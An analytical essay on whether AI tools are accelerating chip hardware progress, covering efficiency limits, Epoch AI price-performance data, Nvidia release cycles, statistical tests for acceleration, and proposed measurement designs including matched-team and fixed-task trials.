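Complex instructions can deliver little additional efficiency. Dally puts the remaining overhead at about 11%, so eliminating it would improve efficiency by only about 12%. Instructions and sparsity already contributed nothing further to the improvement from the H100 to the B200, which came from a shorter number format (2x), a second die (2x) and a slightly better process (1.2x).

Chip packages can still get larger. *台積電法說四大焦點* (udn, a Taiwanese news site, 2026) reports that TSMC now mass-produces packages 5.5 times as large as the area a lithography machine can expose at once, and plans to reach 14 times that area in 2028, with room for up to 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. This would raise performance per package about 2.5-fold, but price-performance would improve much less because the extra silicon and memory cost money.

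Dally's breakdown counts only peak arithmetic, so it leaves out memory. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* finds that memory has improved more slowly than computing speed, a problem known as the memory wall. Designers can keep more data close to the arithmetic units, but faster memory chips have to come from memory manufacturers.

Design tools can reduce the energy used to move data in each new generation of chips. By Dally's figures, reading a number from a small nearby memory takes about 5 picojoules, reading one from a memory spread across the chip takes 50, and reading one from off the chip takes about ten times as much again. Every new chip has a different arrangement of memories and wires, so the tools have something new to optimise each time. They can also optimise the balance between arithmetic units and memory, which engineers have to reset whenever AI models change.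 But doing this work well may only keep each new chip from being worse than it could be. To speed up hardware progress, the tools have to find larger improvements than human designers would have.

Dally expects better sparsity, number formats and data movement to improve efficiency by about 10x. Efficiency rose 1,250-fold in 12 years, and at that pace engineers would exhaust the 10x gain in about four years.

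### Distance to the physical limits

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and puts out one. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the circuit can no longer tell which. Landauer's principle holds that erasing a bit in this way releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

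Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this to estimate how far chips could improve. An operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit result, so it loses 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips achieve about 10¹³, roughly three million times fewer. Forethought describes the gap as roughly six orders of magnitude.

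Ten erasures per operation is probably too few, because a real multiplier combines dozens of pairs of bits and discards most of the intermediate results. If it erased 1,000 bits per operation, the gap would shrink to about 30,000-fold. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) assumed that all 4.3 billion transistors in a processor erase a bit for every computation. It estimated a gap of only roughly 1,000-fold, though its own figures imply about 40-fold. That assumption is far too pessimistic, because it counts the whole chip again for each operation.

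Reversible computers could go beyond Landauer's limit. They would keep enough information to reconstruct their inputs from their outputs, so they would not have to erase anything. They would need very different circuits from today's chips.

Ordinary silicon circuits will reach their own limits much sooner. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimate these limits for CMOS, the standard kind of transistor circuit. They add the energy that transistors use when they switch to the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

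E = Q × N₁ + C × L × N₂ × V²

Q is the energy per switch and N₁ is the number of switches in one operation. C is the capacitance of a wire per metre (how much charge it holds at a given voltage), L is the average wire length, N₂ is the number of wires charged per operation, and V is the voltage. The wire energy is proportional to V², so halving the voltage cuts it to a quarter.

None of these quantities has a precisely known limit, so Ho and colleagues gave each one a plausible range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per operation, and ran the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. For 16-bit numbers, the typical result was 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, with a plausible range of 50 to 1,000 times.

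Forethought's estimate of about 100x within the current paradigm is this same 200x, rounded to two orders of magnitude, so the two estimates aren't independent. Other work identifies limits on shrinking transistors but doesn't convert them into limits on efficiency. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that shrinking will probably stop at or before key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres, little more than the width of one repeating unit in a silicon crystal. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* notes that the industry's roadmap also projects a minimum useful transistor size, even if manufacturing tools could make smaller ones.

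Shrinking transistors alone also can't solve the problem of how much energy it takes to move data. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* lists about 150 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation and about 5,000 for reading a single bit from main memory, so fetching one 16-bit number takes more than 500 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of machine-learning GPUs has doubled every three years. The table compares that pace with a doubling every year.

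| Limit | Room for improvement | Time at one doubling every 3 years | Time at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon, low estimate | 50x | 17 years | 6 years |
| Silicon, middle estimate | 200x | 23 years | 8 years |
| Silicon, high estimate | 1,000x | 30 years | 10 years |
| Landauer's limit, by Forethought's count | 3,000,000x | 65 years | 22 years |

At the present pace, energy efficiency can probably keep improving for decades before it reaches physical limits. If the feedback loop between AI and chip design accelerated, it could reach those limits within ten years, though progress would slow before then as the easier improvements ran out. Price-performance could improve for longer, because energy is only a small part of the cost of computing and chips could still get cheaper.

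### AI in factories and process research

AI could also shorten the work that Amdahl's law treats as fixed, but few companies have published measurements of this. The clearest figure comes from Wei, who said in January that AI had raised productivity in TSMC's fabs by 1% or 2%. TSMC's revenue was $122 billion in 2025, so at the same prices an extra 1–2% of output would be worth $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion a year. That is valuable but small compared with the growth in demand. TSMC expects its revenue from AI accelerators to grow by more than 50% a year, and at that rate it would grow by 2% in less than three weeks.

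Lithography computation is a promising use of AI because engineers do it entirely on computers. Light blurs very small features, so the shapes on the mask have to be distorted to print correctly. Software calculates those shapes, and faster chips or better algorithms can speed up the calculation. But mask preparation is only part of the few months between tape-out and first silicon, so even instant calculation would save weeks at most.

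In process research, an AI system could suggest promising materials or machine settings, but wafer trials would still limit how fast the work proceeds. If every trial needs a complete 120-day run, engineers can do about three in a row each year. Running many trials in parallel and testing some steps separately helps, but engineers still need the results of one round before they can plan the next.

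Faster factories would therefore help research as well as production. Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, promises to cut the 120 days to 50, and to 15 for urgent orders, by processing wafers one at a time at every step. At 15 days, engineers could complete 24 rounds of experiments a year instead of three. If trial versions were made as urgent orders, a chip that needed two of them before production would spend 80 days in the factory instead of 360. That would save about nine months, as much as halving an 18-month design phase.

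Rapidus's advantage may be smaller than it appears, because it doesn't plan mass production until 2027 and other foundries also offer priority lots. Van Gerven attributes the time saved to how the foundry handles wafers, not to AI. The saving still shows that much of the manufacturing delay isn't physically necessary.

### Whether the delays will shrink

Forethought divides AI progress into three loops with different delays. Improving software takes about three months, the time needed to train a new model. Improving chip technology takes many months, because manufacturers have to adopt new methods in their factories and then build up a stock of new chips. Increasing chip production takes years, because it requires new fabs.

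The delays also differ within chip technology. A factory can often start making a new Nvidia design immediately, but a better lithography machine from ASML must first be built and installed. Discoveries in materials science can take longer still. Forethought expects companies to automate work with short delays before work with longer ones.

Forethought gives two reasons why progress need not slow to the pace of its slowest part. One is that AI will improve quickly in the fast parts and then help shorten the slow ones. In Forethought's fastest scenario, software improves at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI greatly reduces the delays in making chips. Forethought cites fruit flies, which can double in number, brains included, within days, as evidence that hardware can in principle multiply quickly. It concedes that general-purpose chips might take longer to make than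 a fly's brain.

The other reason is that the slowest parts may contribute little to progress. Dally's breakdown partly supports this, since new processes accounted for only 13% of the doublings in Nvidia's peak speed. But the largest gains came from number formats and complex instructions, and engineers can't repeat those gains on the same scale. Future progress may therefore depend more on processes, memory and packaging, where delays are longer. Dally, however, expects Nvidia to gain less from new processes and more from architecture over time.

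Instant design alone would make the 36-month project twice as fast. If AI also halved the 18 months that follow design, the project would take nine months, making it four times as fast. This is a real possibility, because money and better organisation already shorten some of the delays. TSMC, for instance, has brought forward its second Arizona fab and now expects volume production there in the second half of 2027. Wei says there are "no shortcuts" in building up a foundry, but he was answering questions about competitors, and TSMC benefits if investors believe him.

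Manufacturing delays have recently grown, however. Wafers take longer to process than they did at 5 nanometres, and major new processes now arrive about every three years instead of every two. Wei attributes the long lead times to growing complexity. AI would have to offset that growth before it could make the delays shorter than they are today.

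## What price, performance and release dates show

At first glance, the newest price data suggest that AI hardware is improving faster than before, even though manufacturing delays have grown and engineers have used up several of the easiest gains.

### What a dollar has bought since 2023

In 2026 Epoch AI published a series covering 24 AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, it divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by what buyers spent on them:

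performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. A chip that runs twice as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones gets the same score for both, so halving the format doesn't by itself raise the score. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars. Nvidia received most of the spending, so its chips dominate the average.

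Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. An exponential curve fitted to the 12 quarters grows by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which means doubling every 1.7 years. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year. But performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year.

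The jump is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks, because the average rises mainly when buyers switch to a better chip. Epoch AI gives almost every chip a single price, so a chip's score barely changes after launch. The table combines Epoch AI's quarterly spending and scores, counting an H100 at its 2025 price as 1. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation that followed the H100.

| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Average performance per dollar | Change on previous quarter |
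|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q2 | 0% | 0.98 | 3% |
| 2024 Q3 | 0% | 1.03 | 6% |
| 2024 Q4 | 20% | 1.29 | 25% |
| 2025 Q1 | 47% | 1.60 | 24% |
| 2025 Q2 | 60% | 1.96 | 22% |
| 2025 Q3 | 72% | 2.27 | 16% |
| 2025 Q4 | 79% | 2.32 | 2% |

The average rose fastest while Blackwell was taking over the market and almost stopped rising afterward. The 2% rise in the last quarter is equivalent to about 10% a year. Chips that improved at a steady rate would produce the same pattern if most buyers switched to each new generation at about the same time.

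Epoch AI also compares two Nvidia chips launched about nine years apart. The GB300, the later version of Blackwell, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as fast, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. That is also an improvement of 49% a year. A comparison of only two chips is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the average pace since 2023 is new.

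### The longer record

The longest careful series of computing prices and speeds is in the economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which covers 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends his approach to the processors and GPUs of 2000 to 2022. Both papers give logarithmic rates, which the table converts to ordinary yearly percentages. The table also includes Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers 470 GPUs.

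| Series | Period | Growth in performance per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, computers | 1945–55 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| | 1955–65 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| | 1965–75 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| | 1975–85 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| | 1985–95 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| | 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, general-purpose processors | 2000–05 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| | 2005–15 | 23% | 3.4 years |
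| | 2015–22 | 3% | 21 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, GPUs | 2006–15 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| | 2015–22 | 21% | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI, GPUs | 2006–21 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips bought | 2023–25 | 49% | 1.7 years |

By this standard, an improvement of 49% a year is unremarkable. Computers improved faster than that for two decades after 1985, and in the first of those decades they matched the pace of the switch to Blackwell. The table also shows that the trend depends heavily on the period chosen, since improvement sped up dramatically between 1975 and 1995 but slowed drastically between 1985 and 2022.

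Growth more than quadrupled in 1985, just as logic synthesis was spreading. Dean's figures start too late to show this change. The jump is some evidence that design automation tools raised the rate of progress instead of only maintaining it, though cheap personal computers were replacing mainframes in the same years. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown that came before the jump.

It is less clear whether performance per dollar has improved faster for AI chips than for earlier GPUs. Epoch AI found improvements of 33% a year for all GPUs and about 40% for the 26 models that researchers commonly used for machine learning. The new estimate is higher, but its interval reaches down to 36%. The older series also measure speed on 32-bit numbers, which leaves out much of designers' work on circuits for shorter formats. This omission may explain part of the slowdown Coyle and Hampton find after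 2015, since their GPU figures come from the same 470 cards. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives an even lower rate for leading data-centre hardware, using the price of a whole server divided among its eight GPUs.

### Nvidia's move to yearly releases

In June 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was moving from a two-year schedule to a "one-year rhythm", according to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia plans faster rollout, lists Blackwell partners*. An improved Blackwell would follow in 2025 and a new platform, Rubin, in 2026. TechSpot (2024) expected major architecture changes to continue every two years, with smaller improvements in between.

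The growth rate is ln(g)/T, so shorter intervals raise it only if the gain per generation does not shrink too much. The next table compares each chip's performance per dollar, as measured by Epoch AI, with its predecessor's in the first quarter for which the series covers both. The dates for the A100 and H100 are launch dates, and those for later chips are dates of first volume sales.

| Chip | Date | Months since previous | Performance per dollar, compared with previous | Growth per year |
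|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | – | – | – |
| H100 | October 2022 | 29 | 1.3x | 10% |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | Late 2024 | 25 | 1.9x | 36% |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | Spring 2025 | 6 | 1.3x | 74% |
| Vera Rubin | August–October 2026 | 16 | About 1.5x | 38% |

Epoch AI has no price for Rubin yet, so its figure is an estimate. A Rubin GPU has 2.3 times the peak 4-bit speed of a GB300, and SemiAnalysis puts its total cost of ownership at $3.57 an hour, compared with $2.36 for the GB300. Dividing the gain in speed by the increase in cost gives about 1.5x the peak speed per dollar. The H100's gain was small mostly because Nvidia charged far more for it than for the A100.

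The improvement per release did shrink. Nvidia made one 1.9x improvement in the 25 months before the GB200, then two smaller ones that together came to 2.0x in the 22 months after it. The release interval fell from about two years to an average of 11 months, but the time per doubling hardly changed.

Annual growth is still a little higher after the GB200 (47%) than before it (36%). But if the GB200 had gone on sale three months earlier, growth would have been 41% after it and 42% before, so a normal delay in one product could explain the whole difference.

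### One rack, several multiples

Shan and colleagues repeat a much larger figure for Rubin, that a Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of a GB200 rack. The figure comes from an earlier SemiAnalysis article by Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*. The article's summary has the GB200 as the baseline, but in its detailed comparison 5.4x is the lead over the newer GB300, at a speed the GB200 can't reach. The cloud company CoreWeave produced the Rubin data by testing an engineering sample, and SemiAnalysis has not verified them.

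| Measure | Rubin compared with GB300 |
|---|---|
| Transistors per GPU | 1.6x |
| Peak 4-bit speed per GPU | 2.3x |
| Peak 4-bit speed per watt | 1.4x to 1.8x |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.8x |
| Output per megawatt, up to 100 tokens per second per user | About 2x |
| Output per megawatt, near 200 tokens per second per user | About 4x |
| Output per megawatt, at 300 tokens per second per user | 5.4x |

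The first three rows come from chip specifications. Each of Rubin's two compute dies performs 17.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and draws 900 to 1,150 watts. Nvidia gives 15 quadrillion for a whole GB300, which is rated at 1,400 watts.

A rack's output also depends on memory, the links between GPUs, and software. A rack serves many users at once, and the GPUs read the model's weights from memory once for the whole group. To give each user faster replies, the operator has to make the group smaller, so the GPUs spend more time reading and less time calculating. Rubin's extra memory bandwidth then matters more than its extra arithmetic speed. At 300 tokens per second per user, the GB300 can barely run the model, which inflates the ratio. Ibarra and colleagues do not take the higher ratio to mean that Rubin is pulling further ahead.

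Software updates also improve the older chips that new ones are compared with. CoreWeave advertises a tenfold gain per megawatt over the GB200, but it used GB200 results from 2025. At 200 tokens per second per user, Rubin's cost per token is a fifth of the GB200's with its 2025 software, and a third of the GB200's in July 2026. Better software had therefore cut the GB200's cost per token by about 40% between those two measurements.

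The existing trend is a fair benchmark for these multiples. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* describes the most efficient chips, which have improved faster than the average machine-learning GPU. At 40% a year, 16 months should bring a gain of about 1.6x. Rubin's peak speed per watt is on that trend, and its output at ordinary speeds is somewhat above it. A general gain of 5.4x would have equaled five years of progress at that rate, but Rubin achieves it only for customers who want very fast replies.

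### How long acceleration can stay hidden

Five flagship chips can't reveal gradual acceleration, such as a first doubling of performance that takes 24 months and later doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before.

| Doublings completed | Steady 24 months each | Each 10% shorter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months | 0 |
| 2 | 48 months | 45.6 months | 2.4 months |
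| 3 | 72 months | 65.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 4 | 96 months | 82.5 months | 13.5 months |
| 5 | 120 months | 98.3 months | 21.7 months |

Launch dates are uncertain by much more than 2.4 months. Techgoondu's *Nvidia steps on the pedal in AI race, unveils annual GPU roadmap* (2024) dates Blackwell's launch to March 2024, but Epoch AI records the first GB200 sales in the last quarter of that year, seven to nine months later. An analyst who dated one chip by its announcement and the next by its first sales could create or hide a difference of that size. The accelerating line's lead exceeds that difference only at the fourth doubling, almost seven years after the start.

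Even then, the analyst has to know that doublings initially took 24 months. Otherwise, a steady exponential that doubles every 19.7 months fits the accelerating line well. The two differ by at most about three months, or 12% in performance, over all five doublings. Eight years of data might therefore show fast progress without revealing that it was accelerating.

### Testing for a bend

Statisticians look for a change in growth by fitting a line to the logarithm of performance, on which steady exponential growth is straight. To test for a change of slope at a date t₀, they add a term that stays at zero until then:

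ln y = a + bt + d · max(0, t − t₀)

Here y is performance, b is its growth rate before the break, and d is the change in that rate after the break. If d is clearly different from zero, the growth rate has changed.

Coyle and Hampton used this method with breaks at 2005 and 2015. For GPUs, they found a statistically significant slowdown after 2015. Their standard error implies that they could have detected a speed-up only if growth had risen from 39% a year to about 54% or more, even with 470 cards and seven years of data after the break. The cards vary so much that their dates explain less than half of the differences in cost.

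Analysts who pick a break date by looking at a chart and then test that date will find too many breaks. Nordhaus instead searched for the date with the best fit, using a Chow test, which checks whether separate lines before and after a date fit much better than a single line. The best fit was 1944, though he could not rule out neighbouring years. Growth rose at that break from under 1% a year to 57%, a far larger increase than anyone has suggested for AI-designed chips.

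A single break would fit a one-time move to a faster exponential. Accelerating growth should instead bend the line upwards throughout. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested for this with a curve that can be written as

y = (1 + c(a + bt))^(1/c)

As c approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential. The growth rate is b · y^(−c), so growth speeds up as performance rises if c is negative. The growth equation for chip research has the same form, with sλ − β in place of −c. Each doubling in the table above takes 10% less time than the last, which corresponds to a c of about −0.15.

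Nagy and colleagues applied the test to six measures of storage, data transmission and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, c was significantly below zero, so they rejected steady exponential growth. But they couldn't determine whether growth had accelerated continuously or in one jump. Two straight segments fitted about as well as the smooth curve, and so did Kurzweil's double exponential. On a score that combines closeness of fit with a penalty for each extra parameter, the curves were too close to choose between.

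They also allowed for dependence between neighbouring data points. When a chip is ahead of the trend, its successors usually are too, because they reuse its design. A test that ignores this counts one good design as many separate pieces of evidence. Epoch AI's 12 quarters are an extreme case, since they contain only one full change of generation. A curvature test on them would probably show strong acceleration, but it would mostly measure how quickly customers switched to Blackwell. The 36–66% interval may be too narrow, because it comes from resampling quarters that are not independent.

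A convincing test would need several complete chip generations, a single measure of performance, release dates that always mark the same event, and a date chosen in advance for when the trend is expected to change. At Nvidia's current pace, five more generations would take until about 2031.

### Margins, memory, formats and budgets

Even a clear bend in the performance-per-dollar trend could have causes other than better chips. Nvidia keeps about three-quarters of its revenue after production costs. If a GB300 carries that average margin, selling it at cost would quadruple its performance per dollar, equal to three and a half years of growth at 49% a year. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips near cost because those companies mostly use the chips themselves. As a result, the performance per dollar of Google's TPU v6e is 2.5 times that of the GB300. If buyers moved to such chips, the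 average would rise even if no chip improved.

Rising costs for memory and other components are now pushing prices up. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that Nvidia is absorbing higher component costs to honour existing orders, and expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January. At fixed prices, that means production costs have risen by about 13% relative to sales. Nvidia plans new prices for the following year. If it passed on the whole increase, performance per dollar would drop by roughly 12% for the same chips. Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, so it doesn't include these cost increases.

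Number formats affect some measures much more than others. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that machine-learning hardware has become 36% faster each year on 16-bit numbers alone. Shorter formats and specialised circuits added to that. Epoch AI's measure cancels most of the effect of shorter formats, but not in every case. Rubin can store a model's weights in about 3 bits each and expand them to 8 bits for the multiplication. This cuts the memory they need by about a quarter compared with a common 4-bit format, but peak arithmetic speed doesn't reflect the saving. Speed figures can also include gains that developers don't use. Dally counts sparsity as a doubling of Nvidia's speed, but Ibarra and colleagues say nobody used the original version because developers had to prune and retrain their models first.

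Research spending is probably the hardest of these to separate from AI tools. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, which lets it pay for far more research. In the growth equation, with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, if research effort grew by 30% a year instead of 7% and tools didn't improve at all, the time needed to double performance would fall from 24 months to 13 within three years. On a chart, this would look the same as the acceleration people expect from AI-designed chips.

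## Measurements that would separate faster cycles from accelerating growth

To find out whether AI tools or bigger research budgets made chip performance improve faster, researchers have to change the tools while keeping the budget, the manufacturing process and the task the same, or at least record everything else that changed. A chart of chip performance can't show which was responsible.

The table lists six measurements that could distinguish faster cycles from accelerating growth, with the results to expect in each case. Companies would have to repeat the measurements over several chip generations, because a single round can show only that a gain exists.

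| Measurement | One-off gain | Faster exponential | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time that matched teams save on the same block by using AI | Levels off | Levels off | Usually keeps growing |
| Results of successive AI models on the same frozen task | Later models add little | Each model adds about the same percentage | Each model adds more than the last |
| Yearly gain from design alone, on one process node | Rises briefly, then returns to the old rate | Rises and stays higher | Keeps rising |
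| Yearly improvement per constant dollar of research | Rises briefly, then resumes its old decline | Rises, then falls only as fast as spending grows | Rises even if spending stays flat |
| Time from a fixed start to volume production | Falls, then levels off | Falls, then levels off | Keeps falling, unless the gain per chip rises instead |
| Effect of repeatedly doubling the computing power of design agents | Fades after the first doubling | Lasts, but stays below the threshold for acceleration | Stays above the threshold |

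Both rows about time are the same for a one-off gain and a faster exponential, so a company that reports only how much sooner it finishes its chips can't show which one occurred.

### Three chips and a misleading trend

Suppose a company releases a chip every two years, and AI cuts its development time from 36 months to 27 and then 18. Engineers' knowledge improves by 41% a year, with or without AI, and each chip reflects what they knew when its project began.

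| | Chip 1 | Chip 2 | Chip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project starts | January 2024 | October 2026 | July 2029 |
| Volume production | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2031 |
| Development time | 36 months | 27 months | 18 months |
| Performance | 1 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| Growth per year, by production date | – | 61% | 61% |
| Growth per year, by start date | – | 41% | 41% |

A plot of performance against production dates will show four years of growth at 61%. This is a one-off gain, though readers may mistake it for a faster exponential. The projects started 33 months apart, and 33 months of ordinary progress multiplies performance by 2.6. If chip 4 also takes 18 months, it will be only twice as fast as chip 3, and growth will return to 41%.

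An analyst who knew when work on each chip started could tell shorter cycles from faster exponential growth without waiting for chip 4. Under a faster exponential, the growth rate would be higher whether it was measured by start dates or release dates.

Real teams keep learning during a project, which makes start dates less reliable. If only half of the growth depends on what engineers knew at the start, measured growth in this example is 51% by production date and 35% by start date. The true rate of 41% lies between them, so publishing both is best.

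The end date could be "volume", defined as the month in which a company receives 10% of its planned output. That date is harder for the company to manipulate than a first tape-out, and it reflects delays caused by design mistakes. If AI saves three months of design but raises the chance of a six-month respin from 50% to 80%, the expected saving is only 1.2 months.

### Matched teams

Matched teams are affordable if they design blocks instead of whole chips. Suppose a company picks 40 blocks that each take an engineer three months, and has two similar engineers design each block, one with AI and one without. The duplicate designs take ten extra engineer-years. At $500,000 per engineer-year, that is $5 million, a little over 1% of the cost of developing a leading-edge chip.

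*Between Spark and Silicon* proposes rules for such trials:

- The clock stops when an independent check accepts the design, not when the AI produces code.
- The AI can't edit the tests or relax the timing target.
- The comparison group keeps its existing scripts and automation, so that AI doesn't get the credit for them.
- The accounts include engineers' hours, computing and software licences.
- Engineers make a series of changes to the same design, because a single task can hide the cost of setting up the AI.

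Measurements of time saved also have to include failed attempts. Suppose engineers without AI finish each of ten blocks in six weeks. With AI, they finish eight blocks in four weeks each but fail to finish the other two within a 12-week limit. AI cuts the average time for finished blocks by 33%. If each failure counts as 12 weeks, the average across all ten blocks with AI is 5.6 weeks, a saving of 7%.

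*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI tool from the design-software company Figma reduced task time by 20%. The researchers, who work for Figma, randomly assigned 100 designers and product managers to do standard tasks with or without the tool, but the 20% figure covers only people who completed the tasks.

### Lessons from software trials

Chip design has hardly any human trials of this kind. *The Power of Large Language Models for Wireless Communication System Development* (2023) comes closest. Student volunteers did three tasks in Verilog, and the researchers graded their time and code quality. Among the undergraduates, 22 worked alone and only five used ChatGPT. Five is too few to measure much, and the models have changed a lot since then.

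Software has better examples. In early 2025, the evaluation group METR studied 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. The developers had worked on these projects for an average of five years, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Allowing AI made the tasks take 19% longer. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) puts the gap between the developers' expectations and the result at 43 percentage points, so they had expected AI to save about 24% of their time. Outside experts had also forecast savings, of 39% among economists and 38% among machine learning experts.

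People can also underestimate how much a tool speeds them up. In a trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, freelancers finished a standard task 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. So a chip company can't correct its engineers' estimates by simply reducing them by a fixed amount.

METR (2026) began a new study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the earlier study now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the real saving was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Some worked on other things while an agent ran, so they couldn't easily report their hours.

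The effect also varied between tasks and people. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the same data to estimate a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

These numbers describe the tools of 2025 and are weak evidence about today's. The problems with recruiting will have become worse, because people are less willing to give up better tools. Chip companies could avoid much of this difficulty by comparing this year's AI model with last year's instead of with no AI. Few engineers would refuse to take part, and the trial would measure how much a more capable model adds to research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues call for this kind of trial in AI research.

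Precision would still be a problem. METR's confidence interval for new developers is 24 percentage points wide, and narrowing it to six points would take about 16 times as many tasks. One company could probably detect a large saving, but not an increase in the saving from 20% to 25% in a year.

*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites field experiments in which 4,867 software developers completed 26% more tasks with AI. But completing more tasks does not necessarily produce better products. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data on 22,000 developers whose review times, bugs and incidents grew several times faster than their individual gains. A chip trial should therefore follow each block through final verification and, where possible, first silicon.

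AI can also change which work people choose to do. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about the extra value they produced with AI, because time saved on a task overstates the benefit if nobody would have done that task by hand. A chip engineer who tries ten floorplans in the time one used to take is ten times faster at floorplanning, but the chip may be only 2% better.

### The same task for every new model

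Measuring progress on a fixed set of tasks avoids the difficulties with human volunteers. Burtsev defines progress as the fall in the cost of completing such a set to a fixed standard, at fixed prices. For chips, the set might contain 100 unpublished blocks with targets for power, performance and area. If the cost per block fell from $1,000 to $500 and then $250 over two equal periods, progress would be steady. A fall from $1,000 to $500 and then $125 would show acceleration in the tools, though not necessarily in the chips.

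*CLOSER-Bench* (2026) offers a template. It sets three tasks for the same design: specification to RTL, RTL to layout, and specification to layout. Agents have a limited budget and a hidden objective, and the benchmark records every run of a design tool. In a ten-task pilot, three agents repaired a local fault, but only the strongest of them did well on the matching verification task, a difference that a set of easy repairs would not have shown.

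The tasks have to be hard enough for several generations of models to keep improving on them. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026) found that agents could improve timing by adjusting simple settings but failed when they had to restructure the circuit, for instance by dividing a calculation into more stages. Every model also did worse with three objectives than with two. Restructuring tasks and tasks with three objectives are good ones to keep fixed, because a future model could make large gains on them.

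The choice of scoring software can create gains that no finished chip would have. *SiliconGym* (2026) used a commercial tool to retest 178 AI rewrites of RTL that had beaten the originals under open-source synthesis. Only 34 were still better, while 98 were practically equal and 46 were worse. In one case, the open-source flow needed 20 cells for the original and 10 for the rewrite, but the commercial tool reduced both to the same 10-cell circuit. Most of these modules were tiny, with a median of 16 lines, so the share that stays better could differ for larger blocks. Even so, anyone who scores a frozen task should use the tools that companies use before tape-out.

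### Design gains on one process node

A company could separate design gains from manufacturing gains by laying out its previous chip on the new process with the old tools. If the old design gains 1.3x in performance per watt from the new process and the new chip is 2x better than the previous one, design accounts for the remaining factor of 1.54. The company could then lay out the new RTL with the old tools as well, to separate the contribution of better layout tools from that of better architecture.

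Revised versions of a chip are easier to compare because they normally use the same manufacturing process. But some of the gain may come from correcting oversights, as perhaps with Jalapeño's second version, so the best comparison is between finished versions of successive chips.

### All the research input

Counting only engineers makes AI look better than it is, because the company also pays for the AI. Cunningham and colleagues calculate growth in research effort as

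g_R = Σ S × g

where S is each input's share of research spending and g is the growth in its quantity. The table applies this to an imaginary chip company, with continuous growth rates.

| Input | Share of spending | Growth per year | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 60% | 5% | 3.0% |
| Simulation and emulation | 20% | 30% | 6.0% |
| AI agents | 5% | 140% (about fourfold) | 7.0% |
| Masks and test wafers | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
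| All research | 100% | | 17.5% |

If a company's chips improve by 35% a year, an analyst who counts only its engineers will find seven doublings of performance for each doubling of input, while one who uses its full accounts will find two.

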